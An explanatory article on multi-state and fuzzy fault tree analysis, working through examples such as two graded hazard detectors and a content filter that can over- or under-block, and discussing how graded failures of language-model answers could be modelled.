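# Multi-state and fuzzy fault trees for AI failures that come in degrees

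## Fault trees, and three ways a failure can be a matter of degree

A fault tree is a diagram showing which combinations of smaller failures can cause one unwanted event, such as a power station losing its cooling. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. Industry now uses fault trees for nuclear plants, aeroplanes and self-driving cars, to find the dangerous combinations of faults and estimate how likely the unwanted event is.

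In an ordinary fault tree, every event either happens or does not. That suits a crash or a burst tank, but it suits a language model less well, because an answer can be right in most of its parts and wrong in one. Two families of extension relax this rule. Multi-state fault trees let components and outcomes be degraded as well as working or failed. Fuzzy fault trees replace exact probabilities with fuzzy numbers, which assign a degree of fit to each possible value instead of specifying a single value. Both keep the structure of the ordinary tree and several of its assumptions.

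### How an ordinary fault tree works

The root of a fault tree is the unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, asks the same of each cause in turn, and stops at failures that need no further breakdown, called basic events. Gates connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree covers a single top event and only the faults that the analyst judged realistic, not everything that can go wrong.

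Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, use a road trip as their smallest example. The trip fails if both the phone and the car fail. The car fails if either the engine or the battery fails. That makes three basic events and two gates, an OR gate for the car and an AND gate above it. Write 1 for "failed" and 0 for "working", and the whole tree shrinks to one rule:

trip = phone AND (engine OR battery)

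This rule is the structure function, which gives the state of the system from the states of its components. Three components with two states each allow eight combinations, and the trip fails in three of them: when the phone and engine fail, when the phone and battery fail, and when all three fail. Each of these is a cut set, a combination of basic events that brings about the top event. The two pairs are also minimal cut sets, because the trip succeeds if either failure in the pair is removed. Analysts look at minimal cut sets before they look at probabilities. A minimal cut set with only one member identifies a component whose failure alone brings the system down, and the road trip has no such component.

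Probabilities enter at the bottom and move up through the gates. If the inputs of a gate are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the others unchanged, two formulas suffice:

AND gate: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The output event of an OR gate does not occur only if none of the input events occur. The probability of the output is therefore 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not occur.

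Dang and colleagues give the phone a failure probability of 0.8, the engine 0.1 and the battery 0.4. The car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the trip with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368. Adding the probabilities of the three failing combinations gives the same figure. Phone and engine fail while the battery works with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.048, phone and battery fail while the engine works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.288, and all three fail with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032.

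Fault tree software often takes a shortcut and adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, here 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40. This is too high by 0.032 because the case in which everything fails belongs to both pairs and is counted twice. NASA considers the shortcut accurate when basic events have probabilities below about 0.1, which is true of most hardware but not of the road trip example.

### Four assumptions behind the number

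The 0.368 figure depends on every event having just two states. NASA calls the binary outcome intrinsic to a fault tree and defends it on practical grounds, because people agree more easily on what failure is than on what success is. They may disagree about whether a new aircraft that flies a little slower than planned is a success, but not about whether a crashed aircraft has failed. In the same passage, NASA concedes that partial failures, such as a valve that opens only part of the way, are difficult to model because they form a continuum. The defence therefore works for catastrophes, which NASA notes are what fault tree analysis generally deals with.

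The analyst also needs the probabilities of the basic events. NASA ranks the possible sources, from records of the same component on actual missions down to standard reliability handbooks. Dang and colleagues observe that precise figures may be unrealistic in practice, because experts disagree and reliable data are often lacking.

Independence is the assumption that does the most damage when it fails unnoticed. The output probability of an AND gate with inputs A and B is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B *given that A has occurred*. This reduces to the plain product only when the events are independent. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme example of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The output also has probability 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01, which is ten times too low. On the road trip, suppose the phone charges from the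 car, so that a dead car always means a dead phone. The trip now fails whenever the car does, with probability 0.46 instead of 0.368, although none of the three basic probabilities has changed.

Engineers handle a known dependence between failures by adding it to the fault tree. For example, a manufacturing defect that could disable both a pump and its spare becomes a separate basic event that feeds into the failure of each. Dang and colleagues justify treating basic events as independent because, they write, the gates capture all the dependencies. This holds only for the causes that somebody thought to include. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that no automated method can find the missing causes from the tree alone, because they aren't in it, and that finding them depends on the informal judgement of experts.

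The last assumption is that the system is monotone, meaning it never gets worse when a component gets better. Any tree built only from AND and OR gates has this property, which the fault tree literature also calls coherence. Adding a NOT gate can remove it, since a further failure could then make a failed system work again. Ruijters and Stoelinga report that such a result often indicates a mistake in the model.

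### Three meanings of "graded failure"

Suppose a parent asks a language model about a child with a fever. The answer names a suitable medicine and the right dose, but advises waiting somewhat longer to call a doctor than most doctors would recommend. We might call this a failure "to some degree", a phrase that can mean three different things.

The degree of failure can describe the answer itself, which lies between fully correct and wrong throughout. Nothing about this is uncertain, because anyone can read the text and see what it contains. In a two-state tree, the analyst must classify the answer as "working", which hides the error, or as "failed", which treats it the same as an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose. Multi-state trees solve this by adding a degraded state, a defined condition between full function and complete failure, and they need a new structure function to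 match. Having more than two states does not by itself put them in an order, though. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a method whose basic events can have several failure modes, and one of their examples is a valve that can stick open or closed, where neither failure is a partial version of the other.

The phrase can also describe people's knowledge of how often the model gives this sort of advice. If a tester asks it 200 fever questions and finds the error three times, the best estimate is 1.5%. But a true rate anywhere between roughly 0.3% and 4.3% would be compatible with that count at the usual 95% level, even if the test questions perfectly resembled real ones. This uncertainty would remain if every answer were either flawless or worthless, and more testing would reduce it. Fuzzy probabilities are meant for this kind of uncertainty. The analyst enters "about 1.5%" as a fuzzy number and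 carries it up the tree by fuzzy arithmetic.

Ordinary fault tree practice can already record such doubt without fuzzy methods, as a probability distribution over a failure rate. In NASA's sample of Space Shuttle data, the rate at which one burst disk leaks externally has a median of 6.58 per million hours and an error factor of 15, which means that the 95th percentile is 15 times the median.

Finally, the word "failure" can itself apply to some degree. The parent and the tester may both have read the answer, and may even know precisely how often the model gives it, and still disagree over whether advice to wait somewhat too long is an "unsafe medical answer". The phrase has no sharp boundary, and people would have to decide where to draw one, because further tests of the model would not settle it. A fuzzy state handles this by letting "failed" hold to a degree, say 0.4, instead of forcing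 a yes or a no.

Doctors do disagree over such answers. In HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating language models' medical answers, physicians mark whether a response meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. They mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and divided over those in between, which is the pattern a blurred boundary would produce. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis measured an answer's quality by the same votes that define disagreement, and that overlap automatically produces part of the pattern. In a check meant to remove the overlap, the share of variation that quality accounts for fell from 8.3% to 3.0%. Also, 94% of the cases had only two graders, so a typical disagreement is between just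 two doctors.

Disagreement can have causes other than vague words. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, against 13.2% where it raised no uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference (13.4%). If the parent never mentioned the child's age, two doctors could share the same idea of an unsafe answer and still mark this one differently because each pictured a different child. Knowing the age would end their disagreement, even though it looks like a dispute about meaning. Such gaps explain only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement in HealthBench has no identified cause, so the 22.5% figure does not measure vagueness.

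The same distinctions apply to ordinary machinery, where they are easier to keep apart. In one fuel system in NASA's handbook, the block valves can only be fully open or fully closed. An engineer may have poor data on how often they stick, which is uncertainty without partial failure. The control valves in the same system can stand half open, and a gauge could show exactly how far, which is partial failure without uncertainty. The handbook also describes a commuter who should reach the office at 8:30. "Late" is a vague word, and the handbook makes it precise, without changing the commute, by counting any arrival up to 9:00 as marginally successful.

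The confusion is harder to avoid with AI systems, partly because all of these things can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Fuzzy methods add to it by using membership functions for both uncertainty and vagueness. A membership function gives each value a degree between 0 and 1 to which it fits a description. Dang and colleagues allow two readings of that degree. It can express likeness, as when 0.295 resembles "approximately 0.3" fairly well, or it can express trust that the quantity has a certain value. So a score of 0.7 for the fever answer might mean that the answer meets 70% of the criteria on a checklist, that 70% of the model's answers to such questions contain the error, that the analyst places trust of 0.7 in some particular error rate, or that the answer fits the word "failed" to degree 0.7. Only the second of these, the share of answers that contain the error, is a probability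 that the formulas for AND and OR gates can use directly.

Learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, raise all three problems. Their outputs can fall anywhere between good and bad, whereas a relay either works or sticks. The frequency of bad outputs depends on what people ask, so a count from one use is a poor guide to the frequency in another. The words for the unwanted outcome, such as "harmful" or "unsafe", also lack sharp boundaries.

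## Systems with more than two states

Reliability engineers built a general theory of partial failure in the late 1970s. Most earlier work had covered only special applications, according to El-Neweihi's survey *Multistate Reliability Models* (1980). Barlow and Wu's *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components* (1978) and El-Neweihi, Proschan and Sethuraman's *Multistate coherent systems* (1978) laid the foundations. Multi-state fault trees also represent partial failure. *Data-driven extraction and analysis of repairable fault trees from time series data* (Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar, 2023) describes a version whose levels run from 0 (complete failure) to M (perfect working order), with degraded states in between.

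This numbering reverses the one in the road trip example, where 1 stood for "failed". Here a higher number is better.

### From gates to minimum and maximum

A system with n components has a state vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the state of component i. The structure function φ maps x to the state of the whole system, φ(x). The system is monotone if raising an entry of x never lowers φ(x).

Two simple structure functions take over the work of the gates. A series system is as good as its worst component, and a parallel system is as good as its best:

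series: φ(x) = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

parallel: φ(x) = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

If the only states are 0 and 1, the minimum acts as an OR gate over failures, because one failed component brings the system to 0. The maximum acts as an AND gate. *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (Murtza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016) applies both formulas to an oil and gas pipeline. When segments are laid end to end, one segment at level 1 limits the whole line to level 1, however well the others work.

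Barlow and Wu combined the two using the minimal path sets of an ordinary system, which are the smallest groups of components that can keep it working on their own. A system that needs any two of its three components has the path sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. They defined the state of the system as the state of the worst component in the best path. If the three components are in states 2, 1 and 0, the worst components in the three paths are in states 1, 0 and 0, so the system is in state 1.

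This definition lets an engineer reuse an existing fault tree. To find out whether the system is at level j or better, the engineer counts each component as "working" if it is at level j or better, then evaluates the ordinary two-state tree. El-Neweihi points out that this makes it easy to extend two-state results to several states. However, the definition requires the same groups of components to be enough at every level, which Shinmori, Hagihara and colleagues (1989) call a strict restriction and set out to relax. Many systems don't meet this requirement. For example, one power station might be enough to keep the hospitals lit, while normal service takes two.

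### Two hazard detectors

Suppose a delivery robot has two hazard detectors, A and B. Each can be failed (0), weak (1) or good (2). For A the probabilities of these states are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88, and for B they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The robot adds the two scores. A total of 0 or 1 means that it misses the hazard, 2 means a late warning, and 3 or 4 a timely one. If the detectors are independent, the probability of each combination is a simple product:

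| | B failed (0.10) | B weak (0.20) | B good (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A failed (0.02)** | missed, 0.002 | missed, 0.004 | late, 0.014 |
| **A weak (0.10)** | missed, 0.010 | late, 0.020 | timely, 0.070 |
| **A good (0.88)** | late, 0.088 | timely, 0.176 | timely, 0.616 |

Adding up the cells gives probabilities of 0.016 for a missed hazard, 0.122 for a late warning and 0.862 for a timely one. Reliability papers usually use the probability of being at level j or better, written P(φ(X) ≥ j), with a capital X because the component states are now random. Here that probability is 0.984 for a late warning or better and 0.862 for a timely one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the 0.122 probability of a late warning.

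Suppose an analyst draws an ordinary fault tree with the top event "missed hazard" and one AND gate over "A has failed" and "B has failed". The result is 0.002, an eighth of the true figure, because the tree leaves out the cases in which one detector has failed and the other is weak. A more cautious analyst might count a weak detector as failed. That gives 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.036, more than twice the true figure, because it includes the case of two weak detectors, which still produce a late warning. No single cut-off between "working" and "failed" gives the true figure of 0.016 when applied to both detectors.

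Barlow and Wu's definition cannot describe this robot either. For a system with two components that both matter, it allows the system's state to be only the minimum or the maximum of the component states. When A has failed and B is good, the minimum corresponds to a missed hazard and the maximum corresponds to a timely warning, but the robot gives a late warning.

Adding the state numbers treats them as amounts, whereas the minimum and maximum depend only on their order. If a good detector is scored 3 instead of 2, the ranking of the states stays the same, but one good detector and one failed one now total 3, which counts as a timely warning. The probability of a timely warning rises from 0.862 to 0.964, although the detectors have not changed. The sum is therefore only a shorthand for filling in the nine cells of the table, and each cell needs its own justification. For example, if both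 detectors are weak and overlook the same objects, the middle cell should probably read "missed".

Systems with this kind of structure function are called threshold systems. *Reliability Analysis of a Multi-State Truly-Threshold System Using a Multi-Valued Karnaugh Map* (Rushdi and Ghaleb, 2023) analyzes an aircraft with four engines, each in state 0, 1 or 2. The aircraft is in state 1 if the engine states add up to 2 or 3, in state 2 if they add up to 4 or 5, and in state 3 if they add up to 6 or more. Even this small system has 81 combinations of engine states.

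### Which components matter

El-Neweihi and colleagues replaced Barlow and Wu's construction with a list of conditions that any sensible structure function should meet. A system that meets all of them is a multistate coherent system. It must be monotone, and if every component is at the same level j, the system must be at level j too. Every component must also be relevant at every level, meaning that for each j the other components can be set so that the system is at level j when this component is at j, and at a different level otherwise.

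The two detectors meet the conditions. When B is weak, the robot's state is the same as A's, whether that is 0, 1 or 2, and when A is weak, it is the same as B's. The conditions therefore allow systems that Barlow and Wu's definition excludes, and El-Neweihi notes that they also allow every system that the definition includes.

Murtza and colleagues write that the equal-levels condition follows from the other two. This contradicts El-Neweihi's survey, and a small example shows that the survey is right. Let a system's score be the sum of its two components' scores, capped at 2. Improving either component never lowers the system's score, and when one component is at 0, the system's score equals the other's, so both are relevant at every level. But when both components are at 1, the system is at 2, which violates the equal-levels condition.

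Relevance caused more disagreement. With two states there is only one natural way to say that a component matters, namely that in some situation its failure changes the outcome. With more states there are several, and El-Neweihi and Proschan (1983), in *Component Relevancy in Multistate Systems*, list six versions of decreasing strength and show that all six differ once there are four or more levels. Three of the weaker ones come from the rivals to the 1978 definition:

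- Natvig, in *Two Suggestions of How to Define a Multistate Coherent System* (1980), started from the fact that engineers often have to draw a line between "failed" and "working" somewhere. Wherever they draw it, each component should still be able to tip the system from one side to the other by crossing the same line itself. *On the deterioration of nonrepairable multistate strongly coherent systems* sets out this reasoning.
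- Griffith, also in 1980, asked only that each single step up by a component should improve the system in some situation, by any amount and at any level.
- Griffith's weak version compares only the extremes. A component counts as relevant if moving it from complete failure to perfect order ever helps.

One of El-Neweihi and Proschan's examples differs from the robot in one combination of states. Suppose the warning is late instead of timely when A is good and B is weak, but still timely when A is weak and B is good. Upgrading A from weak to good still turns a miss into a late warning when B has failed, so the system passes Griffith's test. But the upgrade never turns a late warning into a timely one, so the system fails Natvig's test, and an engineer who cares only about timely warnings would have no reason to pay for the upgrade.

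The weak version allows stranger cases, such as El-Neweihi's example of a system in which a weak first component is never better than a failed one, whatever the second component does. An analyst who finds this in a model has either separated two states unnecessarily or made a mistake in the structure function.

*Algebraic Reliability of Multi-State k-out-of-n Systems* (Pascual-Ortigosa, Sáenz-de-Cabezón and Wynn, 2020) uses "coherent" to mean only that the system is monotone, which differs from all the senses above. It also allows each component, and the system itself, to have a different number of states. A tree can therefore include degraded components and still end in a yes or no, which is often what a safety analyst wants.

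Most of the practical results need very little of this theory. The weak form of relevance and the other two conditions are enough to guarantee that a system performs no worse than its components would in series and no better than they would in parallel. For the robot, this means the probability of a timely warning is between 0.616 and 0.964, a range too wide to be much help.

Monotonicity alone implies that backing up each component works at least as well as backing up the whole system. Suppose the robot's owner buys a second pair of detectors. Only A works in the old pair, and only B works in the new one. If the owner keeps the new pair as a separate backup, the warning is late, because each pair alone gives a late warning. If the owner instead uses each new detector to back up its counterpart in the old pair, both positions have a working detector and the warning is timely.

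If a component becomes at least as likely as before to be at level j or better, for every j, then so does the system. Real changes often raise this probability for some levels and lower it for others. Suppose an update to B lowers its chance of failing from 0.10 to 0.085 but also lowers its chance of being good from 0.70 to 0.60. The probability of a timely warning rises slightly, from 0.862 to 0.8652, but the probability of a missed hazard also rises, from 0.016 to 0.0165. Whether the update is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a late warning. A two-state analysis would miss this trade-off because it would track only one of these probabilities.

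### Cut vectors

With several states, a cut set must also record how badly each component has failed, and it is then called a cut vector. A cut vector to level j is a combination of component states that keeps the system below level j. Gåsemyr's *Bounds for the availabilities of multistate monotone systems* calls it minimal if any improvement in it would lift the system to level j or above. "Minimal" refers to the damage, so the numbers in the vector are as high as they can be while the system stays below level j. Path vectors, conversely, are combinations just good enough for the system to reach level j.

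For the robot, with A's state first, the minimal cut vectors are:

- to level 1 (missed hazard): (0, 1) and (1, 0)
- to level 2 (late warning or worse): (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0)

The vector (0, 0), the only one in the analyst's tree, is not on the list because the robot would still miss the hazard if one detector were repaired from failed to weak. The tree lacked the two combinations listed as vectors to level 1. The vector (0, 2) shows that a failed A rules out a timely warning even when B is perfect. A tree with the top event "missed hazard" would not reveal this single point of failure.

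Each cut vector translates directly into ordinary two-valued events. "At most weak" means weak or failed:

missed = (A failed AND B at most weak) OR (A at most weak AND B failed)

late or missed = A failed OR B failed OR (A at most weak AND B at most weak)

These are ordinary fault trees with only AND and OR gates. But "A failed" implies "A at most weak", so the events are not independent and the standard gate formulas no longer apply. Those formulas would give 0.0179 for a miss instead of 0.016, and 0.150 for a late warning or worse instead of 0.138. Rushdi and Ghaleb observe that "at this level or above" is the natural way to put an engineer's description into symbols but is awkward to calculate with. They calculate with a two-valued variable for each exact state of a component, so exactly one of a component's variables is true at any time.

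An ordinary tree with enough events can therefore express whatever a multi-state tree with a finite number of levels can. The figure of 0.002 was wrong because the analyst left out events that the two-state method could have included. The multi-state version adds a checklist of combinations. Once "weak" is listed as a state, the analyst has to decide what happens when one detector is weak and the other has failed. The checklist grows quickly, though. Ten components have 1,024 combinations with two states each and 59,049 with three, so larger models need algorithms instead of tables.

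States need not be whole-number levels. In *Continuous Multistate Structure Functions*, Block and Savits (1982) extended their earlier method for breaking down structure functions so that the set of states can be infinite. In their lecture slides *Multistate systems*, Huseby and Dahl let the structure function give a physical quantity directly instead of a level number. For a pump, that might be litres per minute. A suitable quantity is harder to identify for a language model's answer.

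### Failures that do not line up

So far we have assumed that the states form a single ranking from worst to best. This is not true of the valve that can stick open or closed, or of a content filter, which can fail by refusing harmless requests or by letting dangerous ones through.

Ranking "blocks too little" and "blocks too much" as levels of one scale causes trouble. A safety team might rank "too little" lowest, so a filter that goes from blocking too little to blocking too much moves up a level. This causes no problem for the top event "dangerous request gets through", because that event becomes less likely. But if the top event is "harmless request refused", the system gets worse as the filter moves up, so the model is no longer monotone. Reversing the ranking creates the same problem for "dangerous request gets through".

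*Finite degradation structures* avoid the choice. Yang and Rauzy, in *Finite Degradation Structures*, informally describe one as a directed acyclic graph, a set of states joined by arrows that never loop back. The arrows run from the initial state, usually "working", towards worse states, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. A simple chain from working through degraded to failed gives the ordinary ranking. The arrows can also branch, so that a component has two kinds of failure with neither ranked worse than the other. Mathematicians call this a partial order, an ordering that ranks only some pairs of states.

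The filter needs four states, arranged in a diamond. "Right" is at the top, "too much" and "too little" are side by side below it, and "erratic", which means both faults at once, is at the bottom. Suppose their probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Suppose also that a human reviewer is absent with probability 0.2 and otherwise checks everything the filter lets through and catches every dangerous request. In Yang and Rauzy's method, the combined system has a state for every pair of component states, which gives 4 × 2 = 8, and an arrow wherever one component gets worse while the other stays the same. If the components are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of its two states' probabilities.

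The analyst then assigns each pair to an outcome. The reviewer can stop dangerous requests but never sees the harmless ones that the filter has refused:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither fault | 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.924 |
| Only refuses harmless requests | 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.068 |
| Only lets dangerous requests through | 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 |
| Both faults | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 |

The outcomes also form a diamond, and the model is monotone. Neither "too much" nor "too little" ranks above the other, so a move between them does not count as an improvement.

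Yang and Rauzy apply their method to a railway control system with nine subsystems, each with a spare. Losing some subsystems stops the whole system, while losing others only degrades it. The system's states are ranked as working, degraded and failed, so the case shows how the method handles degraded states but does not test it on partially ordered states, which cannot all be ranked against each other. The theory for partially ordered states is also less developed. Ohi (2016), in *Decomposition of a Multi-State System by Series Systems*, contrasts it with the effective methods for two-state systems, which use minimal path and cut sets.

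An analyst can avoid partial orders by drawing two fault trees, one for each top event, and ranking the filter's states differently in each. This works well until someone has to choose between a filter that refuses more and one that leaks more. They must then judge how many refused questions are as bad as one dangerous answer. El-Neweihi reports that Griffith proposed assigning a reward to each level of performance and averaging over the levels, but the reward has to rise with the level, so someone must already have ranked the outcomes.

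### When a repair makes things worse

Partial orders fix failures of monotonicity that come from a bad ranking, but not those that come from two faults cancelling out. Suppose the filter consists of a scorer, which rates how dangerous a request is, and a threshold above which the filter blocks the request. The scorer's ratings are too low, but an engineer has lowered the threshold to match, so the filter works. If someone then fixes the scorer without raising the threshold, the filter starts to refuse harmless questions. Repairing a component has degraded the system, which breaks monotonicity under any order that ranks an accurate scorer above one that rates too low.

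Cut vectors lose their meaning in such a system, because a list of the worst tolerable combinations no longer separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. A scorer that reads low makes the filter fail when the threshold is normal, but adding a second fault, a lowered threshold, makes the filter work again. The result about improvement also fails. If the threshold is permanently lowered, a filter whose scorer reads low 90% of the time works 90% of the time. If the scorer's error rate falls to 10%, the filter works only 10% of the time.

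The structure function can stay monotone even when a component recovers, because it describes what the system does in a given combination of states, regardless of the order in which those states occur. Huseby and Dahl's slides allow for early faults that wear off and for partial repairs, so a component's condition can rise as well as fall over its life.

The analyst can restore monotonicity by redefining a component. If "threshold does not fit the scorer" replaces "threshold lowered", the filter works whenever the threshold fits. But the chance of a good fit now depends on the scorer's state, so the fit and the scorer's state are no longer independent, and the product formulas used for every probability above no longer apply to them.

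## Calculating the probability of each state

The calculation for the two hazard detectors took only nine products and some addition. This method, called full enumeration, lists every combination of component states. The number of combinations is the number of states per component raised to the power of the number of components. Twenty components have about a million combinations with two states each, 3.5 billion with three, and 1.1 trillion with four.

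Engineers can use several methods to get the same answer with less work. All of these methods start from the probability of each component state and a rule for how each combination of states affects the system.

### One event for each state

One approach turns the multi-state tree into ordinary fault trees. Wood (1985) showed how to describe a multi-state system with two-valued variables so that existing fault tree algorithms could handle it. Each state of each component becomes a separate event. Detector A has the events A₀ (failed), A₁ (weak) and A₂ (good), and detector B has B₀, B₁ and B₂.

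A detector is always in exactly one state, so its three events constrain each other:

A₀ OR A₁ OR A₂ = true

A₀ AND A₁ = A₀ AND A₂ = A₁ AND A₂ = false

Caldarola (1980), in *Generalized Fault Tree Analysis Combined with State Analysis*, called this a Boolean algebra with restrictions on variables. It keeps the usual rules for AND, OR and NOT and adds the restrictions. For example, "NOT A₀" now means the same as "A₁ OR A₂".

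The analyst then writes one tree for each outcome:

missed = (A₀ AND B₀) OR (A₀ AND B₁) OR (A₁ AND B₀)

late = (A₀ AND B₂) OR (A₁ AND B₁) OR (A₂ AND B₀)

timely = (A₁ AND B₂) OR (A₂ AND B₁) OR (A₂ AND B₂)

No two of these nine combinations can occur together, so their probabilities add up. The standard OR formula would subtract overlaps that cannot happen. It gives 0.706 instead of 0.862 for the three timely combinations, and it makes the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 0.84 instead of 1.

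In *A BDD-based algorithm for analysis of multistate systems with multistate components*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2003) built the restrictions into a binary decision diagram, a chart that takes the events one at a time and branches on whether each has occurred, until the outcome is settled. The analyst gets the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure (*Modelling complexity in system safety*, 2025). The probability of a path is the product of its branch probabilities only if the events along it are independent.

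The drawback of this encoding is the number of events it needs, which is 30 for ten components with three states each. Nagayama, Sasao and Butler (2013) note in *EVMDD-Based Analysis and Diagnosis Methods of Multi-State Systems with Multi-State Components* that the encoding leads to large diagrams.

### Detectors as polynomials

The universal generating function keeps all of a component's states together in one polynomial. Liu, Xiahou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-state system reliability*, credit the idea to Ushakov in 1986. Each term stands for one state, with the probability as its coefficient and the performance level as its exponent. The variable z never takes a value and only keeps the terms apart:

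A: 0.02z⁰ + 0.10z¹ + 0.88z²

B: 0.10z⁰ + 0.20z¹ + 0.70z²

Multiplying two polynomials multiplies their coefficients and adds their exponents. This matches the robot, which adds the two detectors' scores. The product is

0.002z⁰ + 0.014z¹ + 0.122z² + 0.246z³ + 0.616z⁴

The probability of a late warning is the coefficient of z², which adds the three ways to score a total of 2: 0.014 + 0.020 + 0.088 = 0.122. The polynomial's first two coefficients add up to 0.016, the probability of a missed hazard, and its last two add up to 0.862, the probability of a timely warning.

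The method saves work by merging products, in this case reducing nine products to five terms. The total score of ten such detectors must be a whole number from 0 to 20, so the polynomial never has more than 21 terms. Multiplying in one detector at a time takes 297 products, whereas full enumeration would list 59,049 combinations.

Many systems don't add their components' levels. For these, the analyst still multiplies the coefficients but combines the exponents with the system's own structure function. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Analysis of Complex Multi-State System*, work through an aircraft's information transmission system, in which two components add their capacities and a third, in series with them, limits the total:

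performance = min(G₁, G₂ + G₃)

Here G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the components' performance levels. The polynomials are 0.4z⁰ + 0.6z¹ for the first component, 0.2z⁰ + 0.3z¹ + 0.5z² for the second and 0.5z⁰ + 0.5z¹ for the third. Combining the second and third by adding exponents gives 0.10z⁰ + 0.25z¹ + 0.40z² + 0.25z³. Combining this result with the first by taking the smaller exponent gives 0.46z⁰ + 0.54z¹, so the system transmits with probability 0.54. *A Multi-State Power Model for Adequacy Assessment of Distributed Generation* (2012) multiplies the exponents for a solar generator.

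Merging terms is safe only if the merged combinations are interchangeable, and they are not if two weak detectors overlook the same objects. Liu, Xiahou and colleagues list three further limits of the basic method: it needs exact numbers, it needs independent components, and it gives only long-run probabilities. Other researchers have proposed extensions to address each of these three limits.

### Multi-valued decision diagrams

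A multi-valued decision diagram works like the binary kind, but each node stands for a whole component and has one branch for each of that component's states. The robot's diagram starts with a node for A. Its three branches lead to three separate nodes for B, because B's state has different consequences in each case. If A has failed, B's branches lead to "missed", "missed" and "late". If A is weak, they lead to "missed", "late" and "timely". If A is good, they lead to "late", "timely" and "timely".

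To evaluate the diagram, the analyst starts at the top with probability 1 and multiplies by the branch probabilities on the way down. The three B nodes receive 0.02, 0.10 and 0.88. Whatever arrives at an outcome is added to its total:

missed: 0.02 × (0.10 + 0.20) + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.016

late: 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.122

timely: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.88 × (0.20 + 0.70) = 0.862

The calculation visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes. This saves little with two detectors. But suppose the robot has ten, and a total of 3 still ensures a timely warning. After any number of detectors, all that matters is whether the total so far is 0, 1, 2 or already enough. Each detector after the first therefore needs only three nodes, and the whole diagram has 28 nodes plus the outcomes.

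Nagayama and colleagues apply the method to a town that gets its electricity from three power plants through one transformer. Each of the four components can be broken down, partly supplying or fully supplying, and the town has six levels of blackout. If each component's three states are equally likely, the probability of a complete blackout is 29/81, or 36%, because the transformer is broken down in 27 of the 81 combinations and all three plants are broken down in two more.

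The same paper tests a variant that puts numbers on the branches and adds them up along each path, so the diagram needs only one end point. This makes the diagram more compact for many monotone systems, with similar computing times.

Calculations with diagrams can still become slow as components are added. Thornton, Manikas and colleagues (2014), in *System Probability Distribution Modeling using MDDs*, solved three practical systems, including a set of redundant fire pumps, in under a millisecond each. They also generated random systems of six-state components. For these, the calculation time rose more than a thousandfold, from 0.02 seconds with four components to 72 seconds with eight. Memory use rose only about fortyfold, so merging did help. The calculation may have been slow partly because they attached fitted curves to the branches instead of single probabilities, which adds work at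 every node. They conclude that the method is viable for large systems, though a system of eight components is small.

### Components that move between states

All of these methods take the state probabilities as fixed, whereas a Markov model derives them from the rates at which components decline and recover. Suppose detector B stays good for seven weeks on average, then weak for two, then failed for one until somebody replaces it. In the long run it is good 70% of the time, weak 20% and failed 10%, which are the probabilities used above. The model can also calculate how likely B is to fail within a given time, such as a month after being replaced. The basic model assumes that only the present state affects what happens next, while semi-Markov models let the time spent in that state matter too. If the detectors decline and get replaced independently, the analyst can model each one separately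 and combine the results using the polynomials or diagrams. If they share one technician, the analyst needs a joint model with a state for every combination. The computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of combinations, according to Nagayama and colleagues, who consider such methods impractical for large systems.

### When components share a cause

Suppose both detectors draw on one power supply, whose voltage is low 10% of the time, and that low voltage affects them as follows:

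| | A failed | A weak | A good | B failed | B weak | B good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal voltage (0.9)** | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| **Low voltage (0.1)** | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Averaged over the two rows, each detector has the same state probabilities as before. But the probability of a missed hazard is 0.0066 at normal voltage and 0.2626 at low voltage, which averages to 0.0322. This is twice the 0.016 obtained by treating the detectors as independent.

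A Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, can represent this kind of dependence. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states. Here, arrows run from the power supply to both detectors and from the detectors to the warning. The tables can get too large, however. Byun and Song (2021), in *Generalized matrix-based Bayesian network for multi-state systems*, explain that if every component has an arrow directly to the system, the system's table has a row for every combination of component states, which brings back full enumeration.

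Composite states, which stand for several ordinary states at once, shorten the table. In one example, goods or traffic must cross a network of four links, and nothing gets through if the first two are out of action, whatever state the other two are in. Each link has three states, so one row can replace the nine that would list every combination for the other two.

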